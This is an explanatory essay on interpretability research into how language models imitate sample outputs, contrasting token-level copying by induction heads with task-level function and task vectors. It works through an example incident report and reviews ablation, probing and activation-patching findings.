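# What token-level copying can and cannot explain when a language model imitates sample outputs

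## What a model can take from a sample output

A sample output is a finished text that a user puts in a prompt to show a language model what kind of answer to write. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for users of its Claude models, lists examples among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It also advises users to vary their examples so that Claude does not pick up unintended patterns. A model that takes on a sample's layout may also take on its names, length and way of reasoning, and the user usually wants only some of these.

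Interpretability researchers have proposed two mechanisms by which a language model imitates sample outputs. In token-level copying, the model raises the probability of a piece of text because that piece followed a matching passage earlier in the prompt. In the second mechanism, the model forms a task-level representation, which is internal activity that encodes what the samples have in common apart from their particular words.

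### Two incident reports and a mail outage

Suppose a company wants a short report on a mail outage, and an employee pastes two earlier reports into the prompt:

> Summary: Dana Whitlock restored the billing queue at 14:20. Cause: an expired certificate. Next step: rotate the keys by Friday.

> Summary: Dana Whitlock cleared the login backlog at 09:05. Cause: a full disk. Next step: add more storage by Monday.

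Each sample output has 20 words, including the labels. According to the employee's notes, also in the prompt, the mail relay stopped after a faulty update and Omar Reyes restarted it at 11:32. A good answer would be: "Summary: Omar Reyes restarted the mail relay at 11:32. Cause: a faulty update. Next step: install the patch by Tuesday."

The model may copy a name from the samples, writing "Dana Whitlock" where "Omar Reyes" belongs. It may reuse the labels "Summary", "Cause" and "Next step" in that order, and stop at about 20 words. It may keep the clipped tone, with no greeting and no apology to the people who lost their mail. It may also end with a repair for the fault it has just named, as each sample does.

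These features differ in kind. The name and the labels are strings that appear in the prompt. Length is a count that no word in either sample expresses. Tone depends partly on what the samples leave out. The link between cause and remedy is a relation, and the words for the cause and the remedy change from one report to the next.

### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

Language models split text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which "The Dursleys" is four tokens. The model uses the tokens so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

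Suppose the model has just written "Summary:" for the mail outage. It might give "Omar" a probability of 0.55, "Dana" 0.30, and all other options a combined 0.15 (the figures are invented). Because the probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of "Dana" lowers the total for the alternatives. All imitation has to work through these probabilities, including imitation of length, which a model can match only by giving a high probability to stopping at around the twentieth word.

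The model computes these probabilities by passing the input through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token and passes a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current one. The MLP then transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model used in much of this research, has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 heads.

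Heads and MLPs all add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it (leaving out a rescaling step) as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the encoding of the input tokens, $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and the sum covers everything the attention heads and MLPs have written up to that point. Because these contributions add, a researcher can remove what one head wrote, or replace it with what that head wrote on a different prompt, and run the rest of the model as usual.

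Most experiments on imitation use a few-shot prompt, which gives the model several pairs of inputs and outputs and then a new input for it to answer. A typical prompt lists ten words with their opposites, then gives an eleventh word. The answers are often a single word, with hardly any length or tone to imitate, which matters when applying the results to incident reports.

### Four kinds of evidence

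The easiest method is to change the samples, keep the rest of the prompt fixed and compare the answers. In *Z-ICL* (2022), for instance, one of the examples in the prompt was identical to the test question. The models gave the same answer as that example over 90% of the time when its label was correct and over 70% of the time when it was wrong. In *LittleLearner* (2026), the samples used the same arithmetic questions and differed only in reasoning style, from bare equations averaging 99 characters to prose averaging 374. The model wrote longer output when the samples were longer.

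Experiments of this kind can show that a change in the samples caused a change in the answer, but not which part of the model produced it, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same text. Counting shared phrases has the same limit. In *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026), between 20.0% and 43.7% of the three-item sequences in the reasoning of seven models also occurred in the prompt, at the shortest prompt length tested. This is good evidence of heavy reuse, but it does not show how the reuse happens.

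A low count of copied words does not show that a sample had little influence. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five models a secret word and asked each for a story that did not reveal it. The word never appeared in any story, yet a second model could often identify it from theme and imagery, with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The secret was not a sample output, so the result bears on imitation only indirectly, but it shows that a word in the prompt can shape an answer in which it never appears.

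In probing, a researcher records the model's internal activity and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from it, such as whether the samples in the prompt had 20 words or 60. If the probe does well on new prompts, the information is probably there. The model may still not use it, since a property can be present as a by-product that no later layer picks up. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that early work largely took for granted that models use the information probes find.

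A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activity. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the activity that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little. Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by deleting what the probe reads and checking whether behaviour suffers. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), work with this method found that a probe's success need not match the importance of the property for the task. So the recommendation in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), to use probes only for generating hypotheses, seems right for imitation too, since a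 probe that can tell 20-word samples from 60-word ones does not by itself explain why the mail report comes out short.

Ablation means disabling a component to see what the model can no longer do. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, replaced each target head's output with its average over many prompts, which disturbs the rest of the model less than setting it to zero. If the three labels disappear from the mail report when a group of heads is ablated, those heads were necessary for the labels, at least in part. Any damage can hurt performance, so a control is needed to support this inference, and ablating the same number of random heads should do less harm. A null result is weak evidence that a component plays no part, because, as Barez and colleagues stress, models often have redundant pathways, so a behaviour can survive the loss of a component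 that normally contributes to it.

Activation patching works in the opposite direction. The researcher records activity on one prompt, inserts it into the run on another and checks what behaviour comes with it. Take the chance that the model writes "Cause" after the first sentence of the mail report. Suppose it is 0.90 with the two samples in the prompt and 0.02 without them, and that inserting one head's output from the first run into the second raises it to 0.46. The usual measure of recovery is

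$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{without}}}{M_{\text{with}} - M_{\text{without}}} = \frac{0.46 - 0.02}{0.90 - 0.02} = 0.5$$

so that head's output alone brings back half the effect (again with invented numbers). Steering is a close relative, in which the researcher adds a vector to the residual stream, often the average difference between activity on two kinds of prompt, to push the output in a chosen direction. Success in either case is evidence that the activity can produce the behaviour. It falls short of proof that the model normally produces it that way, because an added vector may affect several features at once or work through a route the model would not otherwise take.

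Even the causal methods usually leave part of a model's behaviour unexplained. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical set of components explains 60–80% of behavioural variance.

### Two explanations

The copying explanation centres on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that came next. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". During the stretch of training in which induction heads formed, the model got worse at predicting "Potter" because it now predicted "Dursley" again. The evidence is only a correlation in time, but copying would produce this error. The same error could occur in the mail report, since "Dana" follows "Summary:" both times in the samples. Repetition probably makes it more likely. *Crafting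 a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?* (2024) repeated samples that answered the same piece of dialogue as the test, and the model's replies became more like the samples until it copied them outright. Copying can also help. Once the model has written "Omar", the same mechanism helps it finish with "Reyes", which it can take from the employee's notes.

According to the task-level explanation, the model forms an internal summary of what the samples demonstrate, and later layers act on it. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-studied case, the function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of a few causally important heads. For the mail report, such a representation would have to stand for something like "a three-part note in which the last part repairs the fault in the second", though this description is a conjecture.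 The paper's tasks were much simpler, such as giving the opposite of a word or the capital of a country, and very different from imitating a clipped tone.

### Where the predictions part

Token-level copying needs an earlier match, which is quite restrictive. Suppose the model has written "at 11:32." and should write "Cause" next. The current token is a full stop. In the samples, a full stop comes before "Cause" twice, before "Next" twice, and at the end of a report twice, so a head that matches only the full stop does not favour "Cause". Matching the token before it as well does not help, because the samples have "20." and "05." where the new report has "32.". Strict copying can therefore supply "step" after "Next", but something else must keep the three parts in order.

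Copying is also limited to promoting tokens already in the context. "Install" and "patch" are not there, so copying cannot account for the remedy in the good answer. It could produce "rotate the keys", which would be wrong for a faulty update. Researchers call a task extractive when its answer appears in the context and abstractive when it does not. In the standard abstractive example from *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), the prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, and the model must give the capital of Egypt. Within a single report, the name is extractive and the remedy is abstractive, so the two could well have different explanations.

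A task-level representation, by contrast, should survive a complete change of vocabulary. One way to test this is to translate both samples into Spanish, leave the request in English, and ask for an English report. If the answer still has three parts and a fitting remedy, the samples' words cannot have supplied them. The test is imperfect because colons, full stops and digits stay the same in translation and can still serve as matches. A stricter version would record the model's internal activity on the Spanish prompt and insert it into an English prompt that contains no samples. Todd and colleagues did something close to this with their simpler tasks, adding function vectors to ordinary sentences that looked nothing like the original prompts.

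The reverse test keeps the vocabulary but breaks the task by swapping the two remedies, so that the expired certificate leads to more storage and the full disk to new keys. Every token is still in the prompt, so copying should continue much as before. Any representation of the link between cause and remedy should weaken, and the next step in the mail report should get worse. If it stays just as good, the model was probably relying on what it had learned about faulty updates in training, and the samples contributed little on that point.

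These tests are better at distinguishing literal copying from other mechanisms than at telling those other mechanisms apart. Olsson and colleagues suspected that some induction heads also perform a "fuzzy" version of copying, in which the earlier passage only has to resemble the current one. A fuzzy match could link "Resumen" to "Summary" and pass the Spanish test without any representation of the task as a whole. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) lists further mechanisms between literal copying and function vectors, which carry concepts several tokens long, relations of grammar or meaning, and abstract variables. Imitation that survives translation therefore rules out strict token copying, but it does not by itself establish a function vector.

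For some features, the two explanations make nearly the same predictions. Both predict the three labels in the mail report, so only intervening inside the model can decide between them there. Even then, the result needs careful interpretation because the two mechanisms partly overlap. Yin and Steinhardt found that the heads behind function vectors also tend to have high induction scores, so a researcher who knocks out one group may unknowingly damage the other.

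## How induction heads copy text token by token

An induction head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains how the two heads work together in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. A model that small writes poor text, but its weights are simple enough for a researcher to trace the calculation from input to output.

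### Marking, matching and copying

An attention head works with three kinds of vector, all computed from the residual stream. The current position has a query. Each position has a key, which the head compares with the query, and a value, which holds the information that the head carries to the current position. The head's attention weight on position $j$ is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m} e^{q \cdot k_m}}$$

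where $q$ is the query, $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and the sum runs over all positions up to the current one. The weights add up to one, so a head can attend more to one position only by attending less to the others.

Suppose that in the mail report "Summary:", each first name and each surname are single tokens, and that the model has just written "Summary:". In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the token before it and copies that token's identity into the current position. Both positions that hold "Dana" in the samples therefore also contain the information that the previous token was "Summary:", and both positions that hold "Whitlock" contain the information that it was "Dana".

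The induction head, in a later layer, builds its keys from these marks and its query from the current token. Each key describes the preceding token, so the query for "Summary:" matches the keys at the two positions where "Dana" followed "Summary:". The head attends to those positions, and the values it picks up raise the probability of "Dana" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues found that when the context contains no match, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing.

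One layer cannot do this, because before any head has moved information between positions, the position that holds "Dana" contains nothing about "Summary:" for a query to match. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a simplified two-layer model to look up an item's label in a list of item–label pairs. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training could change the model's weights in only 19 independent ways, and they found that three of those were enough to form an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the right label, and the last outputs that label. With the other 16 switched off, the induction head formed slightly faster.

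Some models produce the same behaviour with a different mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, which the induction head then shifts forward by one. They define induction heads by behaviour rather than mechanism because the weights of large models with MLPs are much harder to analyse.

### The prefix-matching score

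An induction head is defined by two behaviors on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the score of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens have to be random because in ordinary text a head could pick out a plausible next word from what the model learned in training, without matching anything.

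Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated the sequence four times. The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes where induction would send it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P}\;\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, $P$ is the set of positions from the second copy onwards, and $N(i)$ is the set of positions directly after earlier occurrences of the token at $i$. For example, position 32 holds the seventh token of the second copy. The same token is also at position 7, so a perfect induction head puts all its attention on position 8. A head that spread its attention evenly would give position 8 about 3%.

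The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) still relies on it alone, on the grounds that nearly all heads can copy to some degree, so a copying test separates induction heads less cleanly. But Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores in their models with more than 16 layers. A researcher who selects heads by prefix matching alone may ablate these together with heads that do copy, and the two effects could partly cancel.

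### "Omar" against "Dana"

A model's final step converts each token's raw score, called a logit, into a probability. If there are only two candidate tokens and the first has a logit $d$ higher than the second, the first has probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the employee's notes and everything else apart from copying put "Omar" 2 logits ahead of "Dana", so that "Omar" has a probability of 88% and "Dana" 12%. An induction head then gives a third of its attention to each of the two "Dana" tokens in the samples and the remaining third to the start token. If full attention to a token would add 4.5 logits to it, the head adds 3 to "Dana". "Dana" now leads by 1 logit, with a probability of 73% against 27% for "Omar".

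This kind of copying makes an answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If the notes had put "Omar" 5 logits ahead, the same 3-logit boost to "Dana" would still leave "Omar" at 88%. Varied samples also weaken the effect, because the head splits a fixed amount of attention among them. If the other sample named Lena Ortiz, "Dana" and "Lena" would gain 1.5 logits each, and "Omar" would have a 45% probability, assuming that "Lena" started level with "Dana". This may be one reason Anthropic's advice to vary the examples works.

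### Why one copied token leads to another

Once "Dana" is in the text, the induction head promotes "Whitlock", which followed "Dana" in both samples. The match is also now two tokens long instead of one, since both samples contain "Summary: Dana".

Longer matches matter because short ones are often ambiguous. Many models treat the colon as a separate token, and the two samples contain eight colons, counting those in the times. Only two come directly before "Dana", so a head that matches the colon alone would spread its attention across all eight, unless it also matched "Summary". After "Dana", short and long matches both predict "Whitlock", and little else in the model favors a different surname, because "Dana Reyes" appears nowhere. A model that copies the wrong first name therefore tends to copy the wrong surname too. After "Whitlock", the samples differ ("restored", "cleared"), so the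 head's attention splits and the notes can again guide the output. The report is then likely to be accurate except for the person it credits.

When the same passage keeps recurring, each copy makes another one more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this self-reinforcement in a 750-million-parameter model. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability of its tokens in each copy, using 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off, and it rose faster for sentences that were likely to begin with. Sentences that a model generates by always choosing the most likely token tend to have a high initial probability, which helps explain why models that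 generate text this way get stuck repeating themselves.

Xu and colleagues did not look inside the model, but the attention formula suggests why the probability rises and then levels off. Suppose that one match attracts as much attention as all non-matching positions put together. Then $n$ matches receive $n/(n+1)$ of the head's attention. With the invented figures for the mail report, this gives:

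| Earlier uses of "Summary: Dana" | Share of attention | Logits added to "Dana" | Probability of "Dana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3.0 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 4.1 | 89% |

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found self-reinforcement in larger models too. When they repeated "Answer is A", the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating a sentence ten times greatly raised its probability in every model they tried, including one with 65 billion parameters, even when the sentence was made of random tokens.

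They then kept only two tokens fixed from line to line and replaced the rest at random. When the two were adjacent, a few repetitions raised the probability of the second from about 0 to 0.4. When random tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the size of the gap made little difference. A strict induction head explains only the adjacent case. In the other case, the token just before the target changes each time, so it has no earlier match, and another mechanism must raise the probability. It could be a head that matches further back, or a general tendency to repeat tokens that keep appearing. Some reinforcement appeared even when only one token stayed fixed, which fits the general tendency.

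Self-reinforcement can distort answers even when every example is correct. Yan and colleagues gave a model five multiple-choice examples with the options rearranged so that the right answer was always D. Compared with balanced examples, this raised accuracy from 60% to 77% on new questions whose answer was D and lowered it from 64% to 58% on the others.

These experiments force the repetition on the model, whereas *Penalty Decoding* (2023) measured reinforcement while models wrote freely. Reinforcement was still strong when the software always chose the most likely token, though it was weaker for longer sequences. Random sampling reduced it. The effect also appears in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested two models that can listen and talk at the same time by inserting the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up. The more often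 the researchers inserted it, the more often both models said it in the next 20 seconds.

All of this evidence is behavioural, and induction heads are only one candidate cause of repetition. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two lines of research that link them to it. In one, induction heads add so much to the logits that they outweigh the other heads. In the other, certain MLP neurons amplify the heads' copying signal. But *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that distinct mechanisms sustain repetition, and it cites work in which repetition is a fallback for models that are uncertain what to write next. A looping output therefore does not show that induction heads produced it.

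### The original claim about in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to predict better by using the preceding text, with no change to its weights. Elhage and colleagues concluded that induction heads could explain it in their two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might also account for most in-context learning in large models, though they called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

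They measured in-context learning by loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Their score compares the average loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. Early in training, the advantage of the later token jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4, which corresponds to a probability about 1.5 times as high. Induction heads formed in the same short window. The paper builds on this with five further arguments:

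| Argument | What supports it | Models | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Small, and up to 13 billion parameters | Correlation |
| Altered architecture | Making induction heads easier to form brings in-context learning forward | One and two layers | Intervention in training |
| Ablation | Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | One to six layers | Causal |
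| Abstract heads | Some heads that copy random tokens also translate or match patterns | 13 billion parameters | Examples |
| Known mechanism | The weights show how copying works | Two layers, no MLPs | Mechanistic |
| Continuity | Small and large models look alike on the same measurements | Up to 13 billion parameters | Analogy |

The ablations are the strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads". In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the paper treats the ablations as only suggestive that induction heads account for most of it. MLPs can combine the outputs of several heads, so the damage from removing one head is a weaker measure of its own contribution. The paper reports no ablations on the larger models, because the computation required rises steeply with size. Later researchers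 have run such tests and disagree about how much induction heads contribute.

The architecture experiment tested causation differently, by letting each key mix information from the current token and the one before, which does the previous-token head's job within a single layer. One-layer models normally show little in-context learning, but with this change they acquired it. This is good evidence that matching on the previous token is enough to produce the jump in small models, but it doesn't show what larger models add.

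This score also doesn't directly measure how well a model imitates sample outputs. A model can lower its loss at the 500th token by predicting a name that has already come up several times, without learning any task from examples. The score was about the same for two-layer models and 13-billion-parameter models, so it probably misses much of what larger models gain from a few-shot prompt. Even if induction heads produced most of the score, they could contribute little to the tone or reasoning of the mail report.

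### Fuzzy matching

Literal copying clearly cannot explain most of what models do with context, so the larger claim that induction heads may do so depends on a fuzzy version of copying. Olsson and colleagues write this version as [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* and B\* only have to resemble A and B in some internal representation.

The evidence came from individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. As the model processed the German version of a sentence, one head attended to the matching words in the English and French versions. Another handled lines such as "March snake: 0" and "June grape: 1", where the digit depended on which of four types the line was. Each type paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head put about 65% of its attention on digits from lines of the right type, compared with roughly 25% for attention spread randomly across lines.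 Both heads also had high prefix-matching scores on random tokens (0.85 and 0.94), though the translation head's copying score was only 0.20.

Fuzzy matching would explain how the model can predict "Cause" after "11:32." in the mail report, which strict copying leaves unexplained. The full stop has no useful exact match, but "11:32." resembles "14:20." and "09:05.", both of which were followed by "Cause". However, the same reasoning can be extended indefinitely. "Install the patch" resembles "rotate the keys" because both are repairs, and one clipped sentence resembles another. If any resemblance counts as a match, every successful imitation is fuzzy copying, perhaps even one produced by a function vector, and no experiment could refute the hypothesis.

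To test the idea, a researcher has to decide before seeing the results which internal representation the head uses to compare tokens, how close a match must be, and whether the head has to promote the token it attends to or may promote a similar one. The hypothesis then predicts mistakes as well as successes. For example, if any clock time before a full stop counts as a match, a report that ends "by 17:00." should make the model more likely to write "Cause" again when it should stop.

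In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes a test on two-layer models. His team replaced an induction head's attention with a rule that attends to exact one-token matches, or to the start token if there are none. The rule reversed about 65% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the head, and adding two-token matches reversed another 10%. Looser kinds of matching could explain at most the remaining quarter in those heads. Researchers have since described narrower types of induction head in larger models, such as concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word, and symbolic induction heads, which match abstract variables.

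### Limits that follow from the circuit

The query of an induction head with strict matching depends only on the last token or the last few. After "Next step:", the query is the same whether the report has run to 15 words or 50, whether its tone is clipped or chatty, and whatever cause it has just given. The head promotes "rotate" and "add" after a faulty update just as it would after an expired certificate, so any link between cause and remedy has to come from elsewhere in the model.

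The circuit copies from samples and from the employee's notes in the same way, so weakening all copying could also stop the model from reproducing correct names such as "Reyes". Xu and colleagues tried to avoid this by fine-tuning their model to give each further copy of a whole sentence a lower probability, while leaving ordinary repetition of names and phrases alone. The model repeated itself much less, and its predictions on normal text did not get worse.

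## How a model represents the task that examples show

A language model that reads "hot: cold, up: down, day: night, big:" will usually answer "small". Token-level copying cannot produce this answer because the word is not in the prompt. Todd and colleagues looked for where a model represents the relation between the paired words while it answers, focusing on attention heads.

### Extracting a function vector

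The procedure starts with a set of few-shot prompts $P_t$ for one task $t$, here antonyms. The researchers keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. For each head $H$, they record the output $a_H(p)$ that the head adds to the residual stream at the last token of prompt $p$, just before the answer, and take the average:

$$\bar a_H^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_H(p)$$

The prompts contain different words, so averaging should remove most of what is specific to "hot" or "cold" and keep what the prompts have in common.

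Next they shuffle the answers, which turns the prompt above into "hot: down, up: night, day: cold, big:". The words, the layout and the kind of answer stay the same, but the pairs no longer show opposites, so the model is less likely to answer "small". The researchers run the model on this shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises. This gain is the head's causal indirect effect:

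$$\text{CIE}(H \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_H := \bar a_H^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. Suppose that "small" has a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt. If one head's average raises it to 0.22, that head has an effect of 0.12, and a head whose average leaves it at 0.10 has an effect of zero (the figures are invented). Averaging over many shuffled prompts, and then over all the tasks in the study, gives each head a single score. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the set $\mathcal{A}$ of highest-scoring heads:

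$$v_t = \sum_{H \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_H^{\,t}$$

For GPT-J, $\mathcal{A}$ contains 10 of the 448 heads, and for Llama 2 70B it contains 100 of 5,120. The scores are averaged over tasks, so the same ten FV heads in GPT-J are used for antonyms, capitals and translation, and only their average outputs differ. Most of them are in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples. An induction head would also attend to these answers, because each one follows a separator like the one at the end of the prompt. However, some FV heads did not match prefixes in this way on other text with repeated tokens.

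Shuffling isolates the link between inputs and answers. It is less useful for finding heads that contribute only the layout, because the shuffled prompt already shows the layout.

### Adding the vector to a prompt without examples

To test the vector, the researchers give the model a new word with no examples and add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. They also add it to prompts with shuffled answers. These are the average accuracies over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English–French translation:

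| Model | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, vector added | No examples | No examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The percentages cover only questions that the model answers correctly when it has ten examples, so 57.5% means the vector recovers a little over half of what the examples achieve. Results were similar when all questions were counted. The vector does much better on shuffled prompts, perhaps because those prompts still show the layout and the kind of word to give, and the vector may convey these less well. Results also vary widely by task. In one set of tests without examples, the vector produced the right capital 83.2% of the time and the right past tense only 19.7% of the time.

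Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect. This suggests that later layers use the vector to find the answer, and that the vector does not itself contain the answer.

Making a list of likely answers more probable explains part of the vector's effect on some tasks and almost none of it on others. When the researchers converted the vectors directly into words, the past-tense vector gave "received", "changed" and "killed", and the capitals vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". They then built substitute vectors that matched only the top 100 words of each list. The substitute still reached 58.1% accuracy for capitals, but for antonyms it reached only 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original vector.

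Function vectors can sometimes be combined by arithmetic. For example, one task is to give the capital of the last country in the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". A vector for this task can be made by adding the vector for copying the last item to the vector for giving the first item's capital, then subtracting the vector for copying the first item. In GPT-J, the combined vector produced the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples and 15% for a function vector extracted in the normal way. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last item into French, where it was right 6% of the time, compared with 45% for ten examples. Selecting an item and transforming it therefore seem to be separable in some tasks. Writing an incident report requires both, since the writer has to pick the relevant facts out of the notes and then rephrase them.

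### Task vectors

In the same month, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) described a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They take the whole residual stream at the last token after some middle layer, without searching for heads, and call it the task vector. To stop the vector from depending on the question, they replace the question with an unrelated word when they compute the vector. If the real question is "Corn →", the model reads the examples followed by "Plum →". They then run the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with the task vector, so the later layers work from the question and the vector, without the examples.

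Across 18 tasks and several models, replacing the examples with a vector derived from them kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of a normal few-shot prompt, while the models reached only 10–20% with neither examples nor vector. Vectors from different examples of the same task were also close together.

The two studies seem to disagree about how useful the whole residual stream is, probably largely because they intervened on it differently. As an alternative to the function vector in GPT-J, Todd and colleagues added the stream's average to its existing contents, and accuracy without examples was only 9.5%. Hendel and colleagues replaced the stream outright, searched for the best layer, and used different tasks.

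Another experiment tested what the model does when the task vector conflicts with the examples. The prompt paired present-tense verbs with their past tense, and the researchers inserted a task vector for the "-ing" form. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts, it followed the inserted task 77% and 78% of the time. Some loss of the original task was inevitable, because overwriting the stream erases whatever the model had gathered about that task at that position. But the later layers could still attend to the examples, and they mostly did not recover the original task from them.

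### Heads that work against the right answer

Causal scores take a lot of computation because the researcher has to patch every head in turn. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead ranks heads by how far their output on a task's prompts departs from their expected output on general text, which takes one run per prompt and no shuffling. A high rank means that a head responds strongly to the task, but the response may not be helpful.

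Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, examined attention heads whose contribution to the answer changes when the labels in the examples change. Each prompt had four pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is above 7", and the model had to label a fifth pair by the same rule. Some of these heads, the writers, pushed the model towards the right label, while others, the cancellers, pushed it towards the wrong one. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of rule type and model.

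The two groups can mask each other's effects. In the smallest model, removing the writers lowered the log-ratio of the right label's probability to the wrong one's by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged.

The finding comes only from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. They began at 55–61% accuracy on tasks where guessing gives 50%, so they had barely learned the rules from the prompt. The heads' roles also depend on the task, since one group of cancellers supported the right answer when Wang tested it on antonyms. The standard method for building a function vector selects heads that raise the probability of the right answer on average, so it should exclude heads that consistently lower it. Nobody has yet measured how many cancellers this method would select.

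### How several examples combine

A function vector averages over many prompts, but a user writes only one, often with two or three samples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, therefore extracted a function vector from each single prompt. They then blocked attention so that the last token could see only one example and the question, which gave a smaller vector $v_i$ for each example. The full vector was close to a weighted sum:

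$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights $w_i$ were fitted across many prompts. On average, the sum pointed in almost the same direction as the real vector (a cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means identical). When used in place of the real vector, the sum recovered most of that vector's effect on prompts without examples.

When all the examples are equally clear, the weights depend mostly on position, and later examples count for more. When some examples were ambiguous, FV heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. The pair "cut → cut", for instance, fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "go → went" fits only the first. Much of this preference arises because information passes between examples in the lower layers before reaching the FV heads. In one past-tense test, three of ten examples were unambiguous. They received 61% of the heads' attention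 to examples, but only 32% when that exchange was blocked, barely more than the 30% that an equal split would give them.

This exchange changes both where the heads attend and the content they pick up. The changes in attention had a larger and more consistent effect on how well the vector worked, while the changes in content sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. In most ambiguous tasks, the choice of which examples to favour depended more on the other examples than on the question.

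The two incident reports are ambiguous in this way. Both credit Dana Whitlock, so they fit both the rule "name the person who fixed the fault" and the rule "name Dana Whitlock". A third sample crediting someone else would fit only the first rule. The experiments used simple word mappings, but if the results extend to longer samples, FV heads would attend more to the third sample. That would be a second reason to vary the names, besides weakening copying.

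### The limits of a single vector

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector works like a single example that blends all the examples in the prompt. They derive this for a simplified transformer with linear attention and no MLPs, where the blend has the input $x_c = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and the output $y_c = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$, with weights $\beta_i$. A model that learns from this one example estimates the task as the rank-one matrix $W = y_c x_c^{\top}$, which sends every input to a multiple of $y_c$.

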